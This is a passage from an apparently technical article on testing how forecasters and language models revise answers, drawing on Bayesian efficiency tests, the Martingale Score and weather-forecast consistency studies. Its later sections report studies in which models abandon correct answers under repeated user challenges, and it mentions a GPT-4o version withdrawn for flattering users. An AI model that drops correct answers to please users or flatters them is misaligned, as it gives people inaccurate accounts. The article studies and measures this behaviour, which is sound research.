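For ordinary conversations, the tester subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement for each revision, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. Ten conversations like the example above would reach that total, but it would take 75 conversations if each had four revisions of only 10 points. The tester can also divide total movement by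 the total fall in uncertainty to get a ratio, where 1 is the Bayesian value.

Between 2011 and 2014, more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% too much, a ratio of 1.2. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. In a large sports betting market, the ratio was close to 1 after the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

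Noise always raises the ratio. Independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected excess at each revision. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is 0.005 per revision, or 0.025 over five revisions. If the conversation reduces uncertainty by 0.05, a perfect Bayesian would appear to have a ratio of 1.5. For answers averaged over M independent samples, the tester can subtract 2/M times the variance among the samples at the earlier turn of each pair. This correction is an adaptation. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random changes may be a genuine departure from rationality, and a user who sees one reply per turn sees all of these changes, so it makes sense to report the ratio both with and without the correction.

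A model's answers can move too much, and push the ratio above 1, if it gives too much weight to the latest message or too little to what it learned before. A ratio below 1 can come from underreaction or from confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence in favour of an existing belief. To help separate these explanations, evaluators can compare the model's final answer with the one it gives when all the evidence arrives in a single message.

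### Choosing the evidence

These tests assume that supporting and opposing evidence each arrive about as often as the forecaster should expect. A script that splits the evidence evenly for and against a claim breaks that assumption, though it is good for testing whether a model revises its answers in the right direction.

Suppose a model correctly gives a claim a 90% probability, and each report it receives is right 75% of the time. Then 70% of the reports should support the claim. A supporting report should raise the probability to 96.4% and an opposing one should lower it to 75%. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 90%. If the script makes half the reports oppose the claim, the average falls to 85.7%, and a perfect Bayesian would appear to overreact.

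Efficiency tests work better when they use settled questions and show the model the news reports about them in the order they appeared. The events must postdate the model's training data, and the tester shouldn't choose reports by which answer they support. A simulation also works if it first sets whether the claim is true and then generates evidence accordingly.

An overconfident first answer can also raise the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time, then moves to 100% or 0% when it is shown the truth. Its average movement is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.09. The ratio of 2.8 comes entirely from the initial overconfidence, since the model responded to the evidence perfectly. Because language models often state extreme probabilities, testers should check the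 calibration of the first answers before they attribute a high ratio to the revisions.

### What a bare objection is worth

If a user says "I don't think that's right" and gives no reason, the objection can still be evidence. Users may object more often when an answer is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and the model is 90% sure of its answer. Bayes' rule gives:

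(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.33 = 0.82

The model should become slightly less confident but keep the same answer. If the user could have objected and didn't, its confidence should rise to 0.63 / 0.67 = 0.94. The model should expect an objection 33% of the time, so its revised confidence averages 0.90 across the two cases, as the martingale property requires. If a model loses confidence after every objection but never gains any when the user accepts its answer, its confidence will drift downward over many conversations.

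The same calculation shows how informative an objection must be to justify the model abandoning its answer. A drop in confidence from 90% to below 50% is justified only if users object to wrong answers more than nine times as often as to right ones. A drop to 10% requires them to object 81 times as often. Few users are likely to be that discerning, at least on questions where the model is usually right.

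In several situations, the objection itself should cause no change:

- Users object equally often to right and wrong answers. This is also the case in a test where the script always objects, if the model knows that it does.
- The same user repeats the objection without adding anything. If the model counted each repeat as new evidence, its confidence would fall from 90% to 82, 69, 53 and 36%, and it would abandon its answer at the fourth objection.
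- The model has already checked the answer by a reliable method. If it is 99.9% sure of a calculation, the objection in the example lowers that only to 99.8%.

When the correct answer contradicts a popular misconception, users may object more often to right answers than to wrong ones. An objection should then make the model slightly more confident in its answer.

A model being tested usually can't tell a scripted objection from a sincere one, so a tester shouldn't penalise a fall in confidence from 90% to 82%. Without data on how often real users object to right and wrong answers, nobody can say exactly how large a fall is reasonable. A much larger revision is justified if the model rechecks its answer and finds a real mistake, which a tester can look for in the reply.

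Language models may be particularly poor at handling weak evidence. In the simulated trials in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the models' conviction rates varied less with the evidence than Bayesian predictions did, which the researchers interpret as systematic underreaction. But the same models reacted sharply to weak evidence that followed strong evidence, so a model could respond too little to most messages and too much to a weak one that arrives late.

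### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the martingale property to language models' reasoning. They take the model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, on many different questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = intercept + M × initial belief

M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that revisions tend to move high and low beliefs further apart, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, beliefs of 80% and 30% will on average end up 5 points further apart after revision.

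Like the other two tests, the score checks whether something known beforehand predicts the next revision:

| Test | Predictor of the next revision | Sign of overreaction | Example of what it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's regression | The previous revision | Negative slope | A pull towards 50% that doesn't depend on the last revision |
| Movement against uncertainty | The distance of the current answer from 50% | Ratio above 1 | Any bias in revisions that start at 50% |
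| Martingale Score | The current answer | Negative score | A shift of the same size in every answer |

If the average revision is zero, the excess movement per revision equals −2 × M × the variance of the initial beliefs, where M is the Martingale Score. A positive score then always means too little movement.

He, Shirado and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type had a positive score. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative,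 but none differed significantly from zero.

Telling the models to question their own opinions hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Telling them to argue only for their existing belief raised the average to 0.082, but it also produced the only three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning. All three were on the paper decisions, and the researchers don't explain them.

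Entrenchment was correlated with worse forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, set-ups with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score that always answering 50% gives. At an entrenchment score of 0.04, Brier scores were worse than 0.25. The researchers describe this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy, but a correlation between set-ups can't establish the cause. They acknowledge that the study doesn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions.

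The way the study measured belief is a more serious limitation. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. Its instructions asked for its own assessment of the question "as an independent third-party observer". The probabilities therefore partly measure how much the reasoning persuaded the second model, which may differ from what the tested model would have said. They correlated at 0.88 with one person's assessments on 20 problems and at 0.72 with another's on 18, but both people were given the same task as the second model.

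A model can also get a positive score without being stubborn. If its first impressions are too cautious and reasoning correctly makes them more definite, high beliefs will rise and low ones will fall. The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the study doesn't show how they respond to information from a user.

The score also doesn't seem to detect sycophancy. He, Shirado and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users. It scored 0.070 on opinions, compared with 0.067 for a later version, although the prompts differed. This makes sense, because the score measures how attached a model is to its own earlier view, and a sycophantic model adopts the user's.

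### Comparisons with Bayesian answers

Models can show the opposite bias once they receive outside data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both the slope and the movement test to models that chose which experiments to run next. All the models overreacted to new results on all the datasets. Their choices implied beliefs close to the ones they stated, so the overreaction wasn't just emphatic wording.

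Other researchers have compared updates with the correct Bayesian answer, which they can calculate when they control the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated within a conversation, but concluded that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. *BayesBench* (2026) gave seven open-weight models evidence over several turns. On a task about coins, larger models could update too far and make predictions more extreme than the Bayesian answer. Checking accuracy only at the final turn could miss such errors at earlier turns.

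*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a series of answers in which the model's only input is the question and its own earlier replies. The expected future distribution of answers should then equal the current one. This is a useful standard for repeating a question without new information, because a model whose answers drift in a predictable direction can't be following the evidence.

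The direction of the error can also depend on the length of the conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared belief changes in repeated games with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount at first, but by too little in later rounds. Testers should therefore calculate the slope and the movement ratio separately for early and late turns, because too much movement early and too little late can average out to a ratio close to 1.

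## Whether steadier forecasts are more accurate

Most studies have found little evidence that steadier weather forecasts are more accurate, but a recent French study of rainfall found that earlier runs of a weather model contain useful information. Many forecasters trust a storm forecast more when several runs in a row predict it. If steady forecasts were usually right, testers could judge a language model's accuracy just from how much its answers change, even on questions without a known answer.

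### Jumps are a weak guide to errors

People who doubt that steadier forecasts are more accurate often cite Hamill's 2003 study of forecasters' rules of thumb. Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues cite it in *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain* (2011) when they warn against using consistency as a proxy for accuracy.

Zsótér and colleagues compared two possible predictors of forecast error, using nine summer months of ECMWF forecasts of the pressure pattern over north-western Europe. They grouped the forecasts by the number of consecutive jumps, from none to three, and separately by ensemble spread, which is how far the members of one ensemble differ from each other. Spread predicted the error well, while the number of jumps predicted it only weakly. The researchers point out that counting jumps also measures spread, but across successive runs instead of within one.

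Richardson and colleagues made a similar comparison for tropical cyclone tracks, using 139 cases from three forecast centres. They measured each jump as the divergence between successive ensembles. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the same formula but replaces one ensemble with the storm's observed position. The table shows how strongly the newer forecast's error correlated with the latest jump and with the ensemble's spread.

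| Centre and warning sign | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours | 96 hours | 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, jump | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ECMWF, spread | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| UK Met Office, jump | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| UK Met Office, spread | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| US centre, jump | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| US centre, spread | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Spread was a better guide than agreement between successive forecasts in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the two were practically equal in the twelfth. The researchers advise users to judge confidence by the spread rather than the agreement.

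Their results for whole series of forecasts are less clear. The mean divergence of a series had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with its average error, about as strong as the highest correlation for spread. Richardson and colleagues still found no strong link, because errors varied widely among both steady and jumpy cases. The correlation also calls for caution because total movement and average error can rise together even if every revision is an improvement. A series that starts far from the storm's real path has large early errors and must move a long way to correct them.

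The divergence index, which subtracts the overall trend, correlated with error at −0.30 for two of the centres and −0.01 for the third. Taken literally, the −0.30 correlations mean that series that swung more were slightly more accurate. The formula itself could produce this result, because a gradual trend between overlapping ensembles gives a negative index, and large early errors tend to produce large trends. The 139 cases also include positions of the same storm 12 hours apart, so they provide less evidence than 139 independent cases would.

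A later study by Richardson and colleagues examined forecasts of whether a tropical storm would form. The forecasts were jumpiest in the central and eastern Atlantic, where the ensemble was most skilful. In the eastern Atlantic, the ensemble predicted storms two to three days earlier than elsewhere. Jumps were also larger when the first signal came early. This makes sense because a system that detects nothing until the day before a storm forms has no earlier forecast to reverse.

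### A correlation that requires no skill

Even a clear correlation between jumps and errors may not mean much. Suppose two successive temperature forecasts are pure guesswork. The new forecast f, the old forecast g and the actual temperature a are all independent, with the same average and the same variance σ². Then:

- the jump, f − g, has variance 2σ²
- the new forecast's error, f − a, also has variance 2σ²
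- the covariance of the two is σ², because f is in both

The correlation between the jump and the error is therefore σ² / 2σ² = 0.5, although neither forecast has any skill. If the new forecast is unusually high, it will probably be above both the old forecast and the actual temperature, so upward jumps tend to occur when the new forecast is too high.

Pappenberger and colleagues reach the same figure with geometry. They draw the two forecasts and the outcome as three perpendicular lines of equal length. The tips form a triangle with equal sides, so the angle between the jump and the error is 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Earlier studies typically reported correlations of about 0.3 between jumps and errors, which Pappenberger and colleagues regard as a statistical artefact.

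The figure of 0.5 takes account of the direction of the jump and the error as well as their size. If a tester compares only the sizes, as in the cyclone study, guesses drawn from a normal distribution give a correlation of about 0.22. Six of the twelve jump correlations in the table are below that. The baseline for whole ensembles would be different, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is weak evidence.

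For forecasts that do have skill, the triangle gives a more general formula. If the forecasts are unbiased and each term is a root-mean-square size, then:

correlation of jump and new error = (new error² + jump² − old error²) / (2 × new error × jump)

Suppose the typical error falls from 5°C to 4°C and the typical jump is 3°C. The correlation is (16 + 9 − 25) / 24 = 0. An efficient forecaster should achieve this, because the latest revision then doesn't predict the remaining error. If the jump is 4°C and the errors are the same, the correlation is 7/32, or about 0.22. The new forecast has moved too far, and a blend of the old and new forecasts would be more accurate. In the guesswork example, the best blend is a simple average.

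So "artefact" is slightly too strong a word. A positive correlation is a good reason to blend successive forecasts, but it doesn't show that forecasters should trust steady series more than jumpy ones.

### The same trap in a model's answers

Language models could be wrong more often after they change their answer even if changing answers doesn't make them worse. The table shows how often a model's final answer would be wrong if it had no memory and picked a fresh answer to a yes-or-no question at each of two turns.

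| Chance that each answer is right | Final answer wrong after a change | Final answer wrong after a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |

A change looks like a serious warning sign in the top row and a sign of success in the bottom row, where the model usually gets the questions wrong. But the first and last answers are equally accurate in every row, so forcing the model to keep its first answer would not improve accuracy. As with the temperature forecasts, the final answer contributes to both quantities the tester is comparing.

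Differences in difficulty can also make changing an answer look harmful when it isn't. Suppose half the questions are so easy that the model always answers them correctly, and it guesses on the rest. It will change its answer only on the hard questions, so its final answer will be wrong in 50% of the conversations with a change and 17% of those without.

The best check is to compare the accuracy of the first and last answers in only those conversations where the answer changed. Both answers come from the same questions, so difficulty can't explain a gap between them. To find out whether swings predict errors, testers should calculate the index without the final answer and compare repeated conversations about the same question. These checks adapt the reasoning about weather forecasts but don't come from the meteorological studies.

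### When a repeated risk deserves more weight

Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, argue that earlier studies reached their conclusion too soon. Most of those studies covered ordinary weather and smoothly varying quantities such as temperature, and they reduced each series of forecasts to a single measure of variability. Forecasters, however, usually raise the question when dangerous weather is possible. Marchal and colleagues therefore studied rainfall and asked more specifically whether a risk is more likely to come true if earlier runs also contained it.

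The study used the French weather service's regional ensemble, which has 17 members and runs four times a day. For each of 362 days between July 2022 and June 2023, it used the previous day's four runs to calculate the chance that rainfall would exceed a given amount in each of 164 areas of France with a radius of 25 km. If at least one member of the latest run exceeded that amount, the "risk persistence" was the number of earlier runs, from 0 to 3, that also had such a member.

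Across all cases, the latest run's probabilities were reliable. But at most rainfall amounts, it overestimated risks that had just appeared and underestimated persistent ones, which all three earlier runs had also contained. The higher probabilities of persistent risks don't fully explain this pattern, because the latest run still greatly underestimated those risks at every rainfall amount when the researchers looked only at probabilities of 15% or less (one or two members out of 17).

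They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for converting predictors into a probability. It performed poorly when the latest run's probability was the only predictor, and for 10 mm of rain it made the forecasts less reliable. Adding persistence as a predictor made the forecasts more reliable than the originals. For 30 mm of rain, a forecast of 20% became 30% if the risk was in all three earlier runs, while the probability of a risk that had just appeared fell almost to zero. Persistence also improved an ensemble that pooled all four runs.

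However, although persistence made the probabilities better calibrated, it made no difference to discrimination, the ability to tell days when heavy rain falls from days when it doesn't. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the regression raised and lowered probabilities without changing their order. That can't be the whole explanation, because the regression ranks a persistent risk of 20% above a new risk of 40%. But new risks of 40% were rare, so the order probably changed too seldom to affect the result.

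The study covers one ensemble, one year and one kind of weather, and the researchers think persistence might be less useful in an ensemble with more members. A small ensemble often misses a real risk by chance. If the true risk is 5% and the members are independent, a run of 17 members will contain no sign of it 42% of the time. Marchal and colleagues describe this as a possible "memory loss", which a record of earlier runs would partly repair. If so, persistence helps because earlier runs add information that the latest run lacked, and steadiness in itself is not a sign of accuracy.

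Sampling alone doesn't explain why persistence also improved the pooled ensemble, which already contained the members of all four runs. A likely reason is that members of the same run share its errors, so four members from four different runs are stronger evidence than four from one run.

These results are compatible with the cyclone study, because persistence is different from steadiness. Successive probabilities of 6, 41, 6 and 41% have the highest possible persistence, since every run contained the risk, but their Flip-Flop Index is 35 points. Probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 12% have an index of zero but no persistence, and the 12% is probably too high.

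Testers could adapt the idea to sampled answers. An answer that appears in 2 of 17 samples at the latest turn may deserve more weight if it also appeared at earlier turns. The samples should come from separate conversations, since an answer may persist within one conversation only because the model's earlier replies are in its context.

### How much movement accuracy requires

A forecaster can't become more accurate without changing some forecasts. We can use the Brier score to work out how much movement a given improvement should involve. If a forecaster revises a probability from p to q, and the true probability is q, the expected score improves by (q − p)². For example, if the true chance is 80%, revising a forecast from 60% to 80% lowers the expected score from 0.20 to 0.16, an improvement of 0.04, which is the square of the revision.

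For an efficient forecaster, the average squared revision therefore equals the average improvement in the Brier score. If the average squared revision is larger than the improvement, the forecaster revised too much, and if it is smaller, too little. Regnier's two made-up systems both improve by 0.08. The efficient system has an average squared revision of 0.08, and the inefficient one has about 0.10, roughly a quarter more for the same improvement. Using this comparison to score a language model is an adaptation, and it requires outcomes, unlike the efficiency tests that need only the forecasts.

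The continuous ranked probability score has the same property, with the divergence in place of the squared revision. Richardson and colleagues found that the average divergence between successive cyclone forecasts was about equal to the average drop in error from one forecast to the next. The match was particularly close for the ECMWF ensemble, where it held at all lead times. Its revisions were therefore about as large, on average, as the improvement justified, although the match didn't hold in individual cases.

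Unnecessary revisions don't always make forecasts less accurate, as with the artificial temperature series whose errors alternated in sign. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulate two forecasters of a product's sales. One makes revisions three times as large as the other's, but the two are practically equally accurate at every stage.

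### Steadier systems compared

Steadier forecasts can be less accurate, as older weather models show. Pappenberger and colleagues note that the models of 20 to 30 years earlier gave more consistent forecasts than those of 2011. Their coarse grids and crude physics made them less sensitive to small differences in the starting conditions. Meteorologists could make a modern model steadier by lowering its resolution or artificially smoothing its output, but its forecasts would be less skilful.

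An upgrade that makes forecasts more accurate can also make them steadier, if it corrects whatever was causing the jumps. The UK Met Office upgraded its ensemble in December 2019, and the US centre upgraded its own in September 2020. Both ensembles had jumped more than ECMWF's before the upgrades, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference afterwards. The upgrades improved the cyclone forecasts and increased the spread of the ensembles. An ensemble that represents more of the real uncertainty overlaps more with the next one, so it is less likely to jump.

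Combining several models can have a similar effect. Griffiths and colleagues compared the official wind-direction forecasts for southern Australia in the winter of 2020 with automated guidance that blended several weather models and corrected their biases. For forecasts issued one to three days ahead, the Circular Flip-Flop Index exceeded 30° in 2.5% of cases for the official forecasts and 0.5% for the guidance. The guidance was also slightly more skilful at these lead times. At longer ones, the two were very similar in consistency and skill.

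The official forecasts often started from a blend of models too, but the meteorologist on duty chose which models to use and could edit the result by hand. Those choices may have made the forecasts change more from one issue to the next without making them more accurate. The comparison helped the Australian bureau decide to rely more on automated guidance.

The evidence from machine learning is mixed. *AICON* compares the German weather service's model of that name, which became fully operational in March 2026, with the physical model ICON. In April 2026, AICON scored lower than ICON on the paper's own version of the Flip-Flop Index for wind speed, humidity, surface pressure and precipitation, both in the tropics and further north.

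Over a full year, AICON was more accurate for most surface variables in the first few days of a forecast, but it did less well on surface pressure after about the second day. For surface pressure, therefore, the steadier model was often less accurate, although the comparisons of steadiness and accuracy cover different periods.

AICON may be steadier partly because its forecasts are smoother. They have less small-scale variation than ICON's, and AICON underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku even more than ICON did. A model that rarely predicts extremes has fewer extreme forecasts to revise. A language model that always answers close to 50% would look steady for the same reason.

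### Making forecasts steadier on purpose

Comparisons between systems can't isolate the accuracy lost by making forecasts more stable, because the systems differ in many other ways. Researchers in business forecasting have measured this loss more directly by stabilising the forecasts of a single system.

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *On Forecast Stability*, blend each new forecast with the previous one:

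published forecast = w × previous forecast + (1 − w) × new forecast

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a higher weight gives more stability. "Partial interpolation" uses the original version of the previous forecast, while "full interpolation" uses the published version, so older forecasts continue to have some influence. With w = 0.5, full interpolation changes the probabilities 70%, 40% and 70% to 70%, 55% and 62.5%, and the Flip-Flop Index falls from 30 points to 7.5.

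Blending reduces flip-flops, but it also delays justified revisions and can make revisions predictable. If strong evidence moves the original forecasts from 20% to 80% and they stay there, full interpolation publishes 20, 50, 65 and 72.5%. Each revision is half the size of the one before, which is the kind of underreaction that Nordhaus's regression detects.

Blending can improve accuracy when the original forecasts moved because of noise, since it averages some of the noise away. If they moved because of new information, blending discards part of that information. Godahewa and colleagues tested five forecasting methods on four datasets. On some datasets the blended forecasts were steadier and more accurate, and on the others they were much steadier but slightly less accurate.

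Van Belle and colleagues instead built stability into a neural network's training, by having it minimize a weighted average of its forecast error and the distance between its successive forecasts for the same date. They tested it on 48,000 monthly series from business, economics and demography, and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products. The table shows how much instability they could remove for a given loss of accuracy, compared with the same network trained only for accuracy.

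| Increase in forecast error | Less instability, monthly series | Less instability, Walmart sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 45% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first gains in stability reduced accuracy much less than later ones did. On the monthly series, removing the first quarter of the instability raised the error by only 0.5%, but removing about two thirds raised it by 10%. Most of the small revisions evidently contributed little to accuracy.

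The two datasets also differ in how much revising improves accuracy. When Van Belle and colleagues never revised the network's first forecast for each date, the error rose by 29% on the monthly series but only 4.3% on the Walmart sales. New observations were evidently much more informative in the monthly data. In conversations, the accuracy a model loses by keeping its answers stable will likewise depend on how much the user's later messages add.

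Forecasters don't always have to give up accuracy to gain stability. Exponential smoothing, a traditional method that gives more weight to recent observations, was 7 to 8% less accurate and 13% less stable on the monthly series than the network trained only for accuracy. Van Belle and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pritularga and Kourentzes, which found only a weak correlation between accuracy and stability in forecasts for managing inventory.

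### When people revise their forecasts

Human forecasters, unlike these systems, decide for themselves when to revise. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019) studied 150 people who predicted the score of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season. They could change a prediction at any time before kick-off but did so for only 6.3% of their 57,000 forecasts.

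The revised predictions gave the correct score 7.7% of the time. The same players' first predictions for those matches would have been correct 9.2% of the time, almost the same as the 9.3% for unrevised predictions. The difference between the first and revised predictions is about 54 correct scores out of roughly 3,600. Because the comparison uses the same players and the same matches, neither skill nor difficulty can explain the gap, as they might if it only correlated changes with wrong final answers.

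Singleton and colleagues found that the revisions were generally excessive, especially when players raised the number of goals. However, judging revisions by exact scores can count against reasonable ones. High scores are rare in football, so a player who moves from 1–0 to 3–1 may have good reason to expect more goals and still be less likely to get the exact score right. The players also didn't have to use evidence, and the study doesn't record why they changed their minds. It shows that unprompted revisions can make forecasts worse, but it is weaker evidence about revisions that respond to news.

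Revision looks better in geopolitical forecasting, where relevant news can arrive over weeks or months. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made frequent, small updates tended to be more accurate. This is a correlation, so the updates may not have caused the accuracy. Following the news closely could both make people more accurate and give them more occasions to update.

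The finding is about how many revisions there are and how large they are, not whether they reverse direction. The Flip-Flop Index can't test it, because a series of small steps in one direction scores zero, and so does a single jump. To check whether the same pattern holds for language models, testers would need to record how often each model revises its answer and by how much.

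## How language models revise their answers in conversation

People who revised their football predictions made them slightly worse, but frequent updaters in geopolitical forecasting tended to do better. Revision also has mixed effects in experiments on language models, depending on what the user said and how often the model's first answer was right.

### From one challenge to twenty-five turns

The FlipFlop experiment is the usual starting point. Laban and colleagues (2023) tested ten models with five kinds of challenge and found that challenges lowered accuracy.

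Later tests use longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's previous reply. Researchers have also become more careful about controls. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compares its own design with fourteen earlier tests, none of which fully replayed the same conversation without the challenge. Seven had a partial version of this control, but FlipFlop had none, so some of the changes it counted might have happened without a challenge.

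### What the usual measures record

Most studies report a flip rate, usually the share of right answers that the model abandons. They should report this right-to-wrong rate together with the wrong-to-right rate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives both for a Qwen and a Llama model. Under the same challenges, the two models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. Both initially answered a little over 82% of the questions correctly, so a single challenge cut their accuracy to about 50%.

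For longer conversations, Li and colleagues proposed two measures in *Firm or Fickle?*. One is the turn of the first flip. The other is Position-Weighted Consistency, which gives early answers more weight:

Position-Weighted Consistency = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

Each s is 1 if the model still gives the right answer after that challenge and 0 if it doesn't. The discount γ is between 0 and ½, so each answer counts for more than all later answers combined.

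The table shows these measures for made-up conversations that each start with a right answer and contain five challenges (R = right, W = wrong). The Flip-Flop Index includes the first answer and counts right as 1 and wrong as 0.

| Answers after each challenge | Last answer differs from first | First flip | Follow-up accuracy | Position-Weighted Consistency (γ = 0.4) | Flip-Flop Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
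| R W W W W | Yes | 2 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| W R R R R | No | 1 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| W R W R W | Yes | 1 | 40% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| R R R R W | Yes | 5 | 80% | 1.62 | 0 |
| W W W W W | Yes | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row switched to a wrong answer at the second challenge and never switched back, while the model in the second row returned to the right answer immediately after its first error. Position-Weighted Consistency, the turn of the first flip and the Flip-Flop Index all rank the first model higher, although the second was right four times as often. Li and colleagues say that Position-Weighted Consistency rewards quick recovery, but it does so only when the models being compared first failed at the same turn.

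The Flip-Flop Index also counts reversals, which separates the second row from the third. But it gives the first, fourth and last rows the same perfect score, even though those conversations differ widely on the other measures. Measures based on correctness miss a switch from one wrong option to another and back, which the unordered index would count. They also miss a stated probability that falls from 95% to 55% and then returns to 95%, unless the answer changes too.

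The turn of the first flip is also undefined when a model never flips. The formula in *Firm or Fickle?* gives such a conversation a value one greater than the number of turns in the test, but the paper's text gives it −1, which would lower the average of the steadiest models. Reporting the share of conversations without a flip separately is clearer. The paper's text and table also give different values for some results, including the average for Gemini 1.5 Flash (2.65 or 3.88).

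### Transition tables and long-run accuracy

He and colleagues model a conversation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next answer being right depends only on whether the current one is. They estimate two rates from the data: the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. A made-up transition table might look like this:

| Current answer | Next answer right | Next answer wrong |
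|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 5% |
| Wrong | 10% | 90% |

If 80% of the answers are right now, 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78% will be right at the next turn. Accuracy keeps falling until the model corrects as many answers as it spoils:

long-run accuracy = wrong-to-right rate / (right-to-wrong rate + wrong-to-right rate)

Long-run accuracy here is 0.10 / 0.15, or 67%. Each turn, the gap between current accuracy and this level shrinks by 15%, the sum of the two rates.

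He et al. gave GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash multiple-choice mathematics questions, then sent the same short message nine times, either telling the model to think again, asking if it was sure, or telling it that it was wrong. They estimated the rates from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. When they told the model to think again, the predicted accuracy of the tenth answer was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini.

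When the user repeatedly told GPT-4.1-nano that it was wrong, the model's accuracy started at 31.5% and had a long-run value of 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

The long-run accuracy can be far outside the observed range. When the user kept asking if it was sure, Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, yet its long-run accuracy was 25.8%. If the lowest value came on the last turn and the gap kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, accuracy would take more than 60 follow-ups to get within a percentage point of the long-run figure, and few users would ask that many times.

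Long-run accuracy also doesn't show how often a model switches between right and wrong answers. If a model changes 5% of its right answers to wrong and 10% of its wrong answers to right each turn, its accuracy settles at 67%. A second model with rates of 25% and 50% settles at the same accuracy. Once settled, though, the first model switches on about 7% of questions per turn and the second on 33%. The full transition table shows this difference, as would a revision index.

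The chain can match average accuracy well without accurately describing individual conversations. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that most models tend to return to their usual answer, so a model that has just abandoned that answer may be more likely to go back to it than a memoryless chain implies.

### Reasoning models under repeated challenge

In February 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 700 factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent it eight challenges in random order. Some challenges only questioned the answer, some applied social or emotional pressure, and others suggested a wrong option.

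The table's second column of figures comes from the paper's counts of how each conversation went. The last column is first-answer accuracy multiplied by follow-up accuracy, so a question the model first got wrong counts as wrong even if the model later corrected its answer.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers abandoned at least once | Follow-up answers right, questions first answered correctly | Follow-up answers right, all questions |
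|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 4.8% | 98.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 5.7% | 98.9% | 81.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 6.5% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13.2% | 96.3% | 79.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 14.2% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 16.1% | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 20.3% | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 40.4% | 89.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 52.3% | 86.3% | 81.9% |

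Claude 4.5 was the least steady, but it started with the most right answers. After all its changes, it still did about as well over the whole set as GPT-5.1, which hardly ever changed a right answer. Claude 4.5 also faced challenges on harder questions because it answered more of them correctly at first, but this explains little of the gap in steadiness. It had 86 more right first answers than GPT-5.1, and even if it had abandoned all 86, they would account for only 13 of its 52 percentage points.

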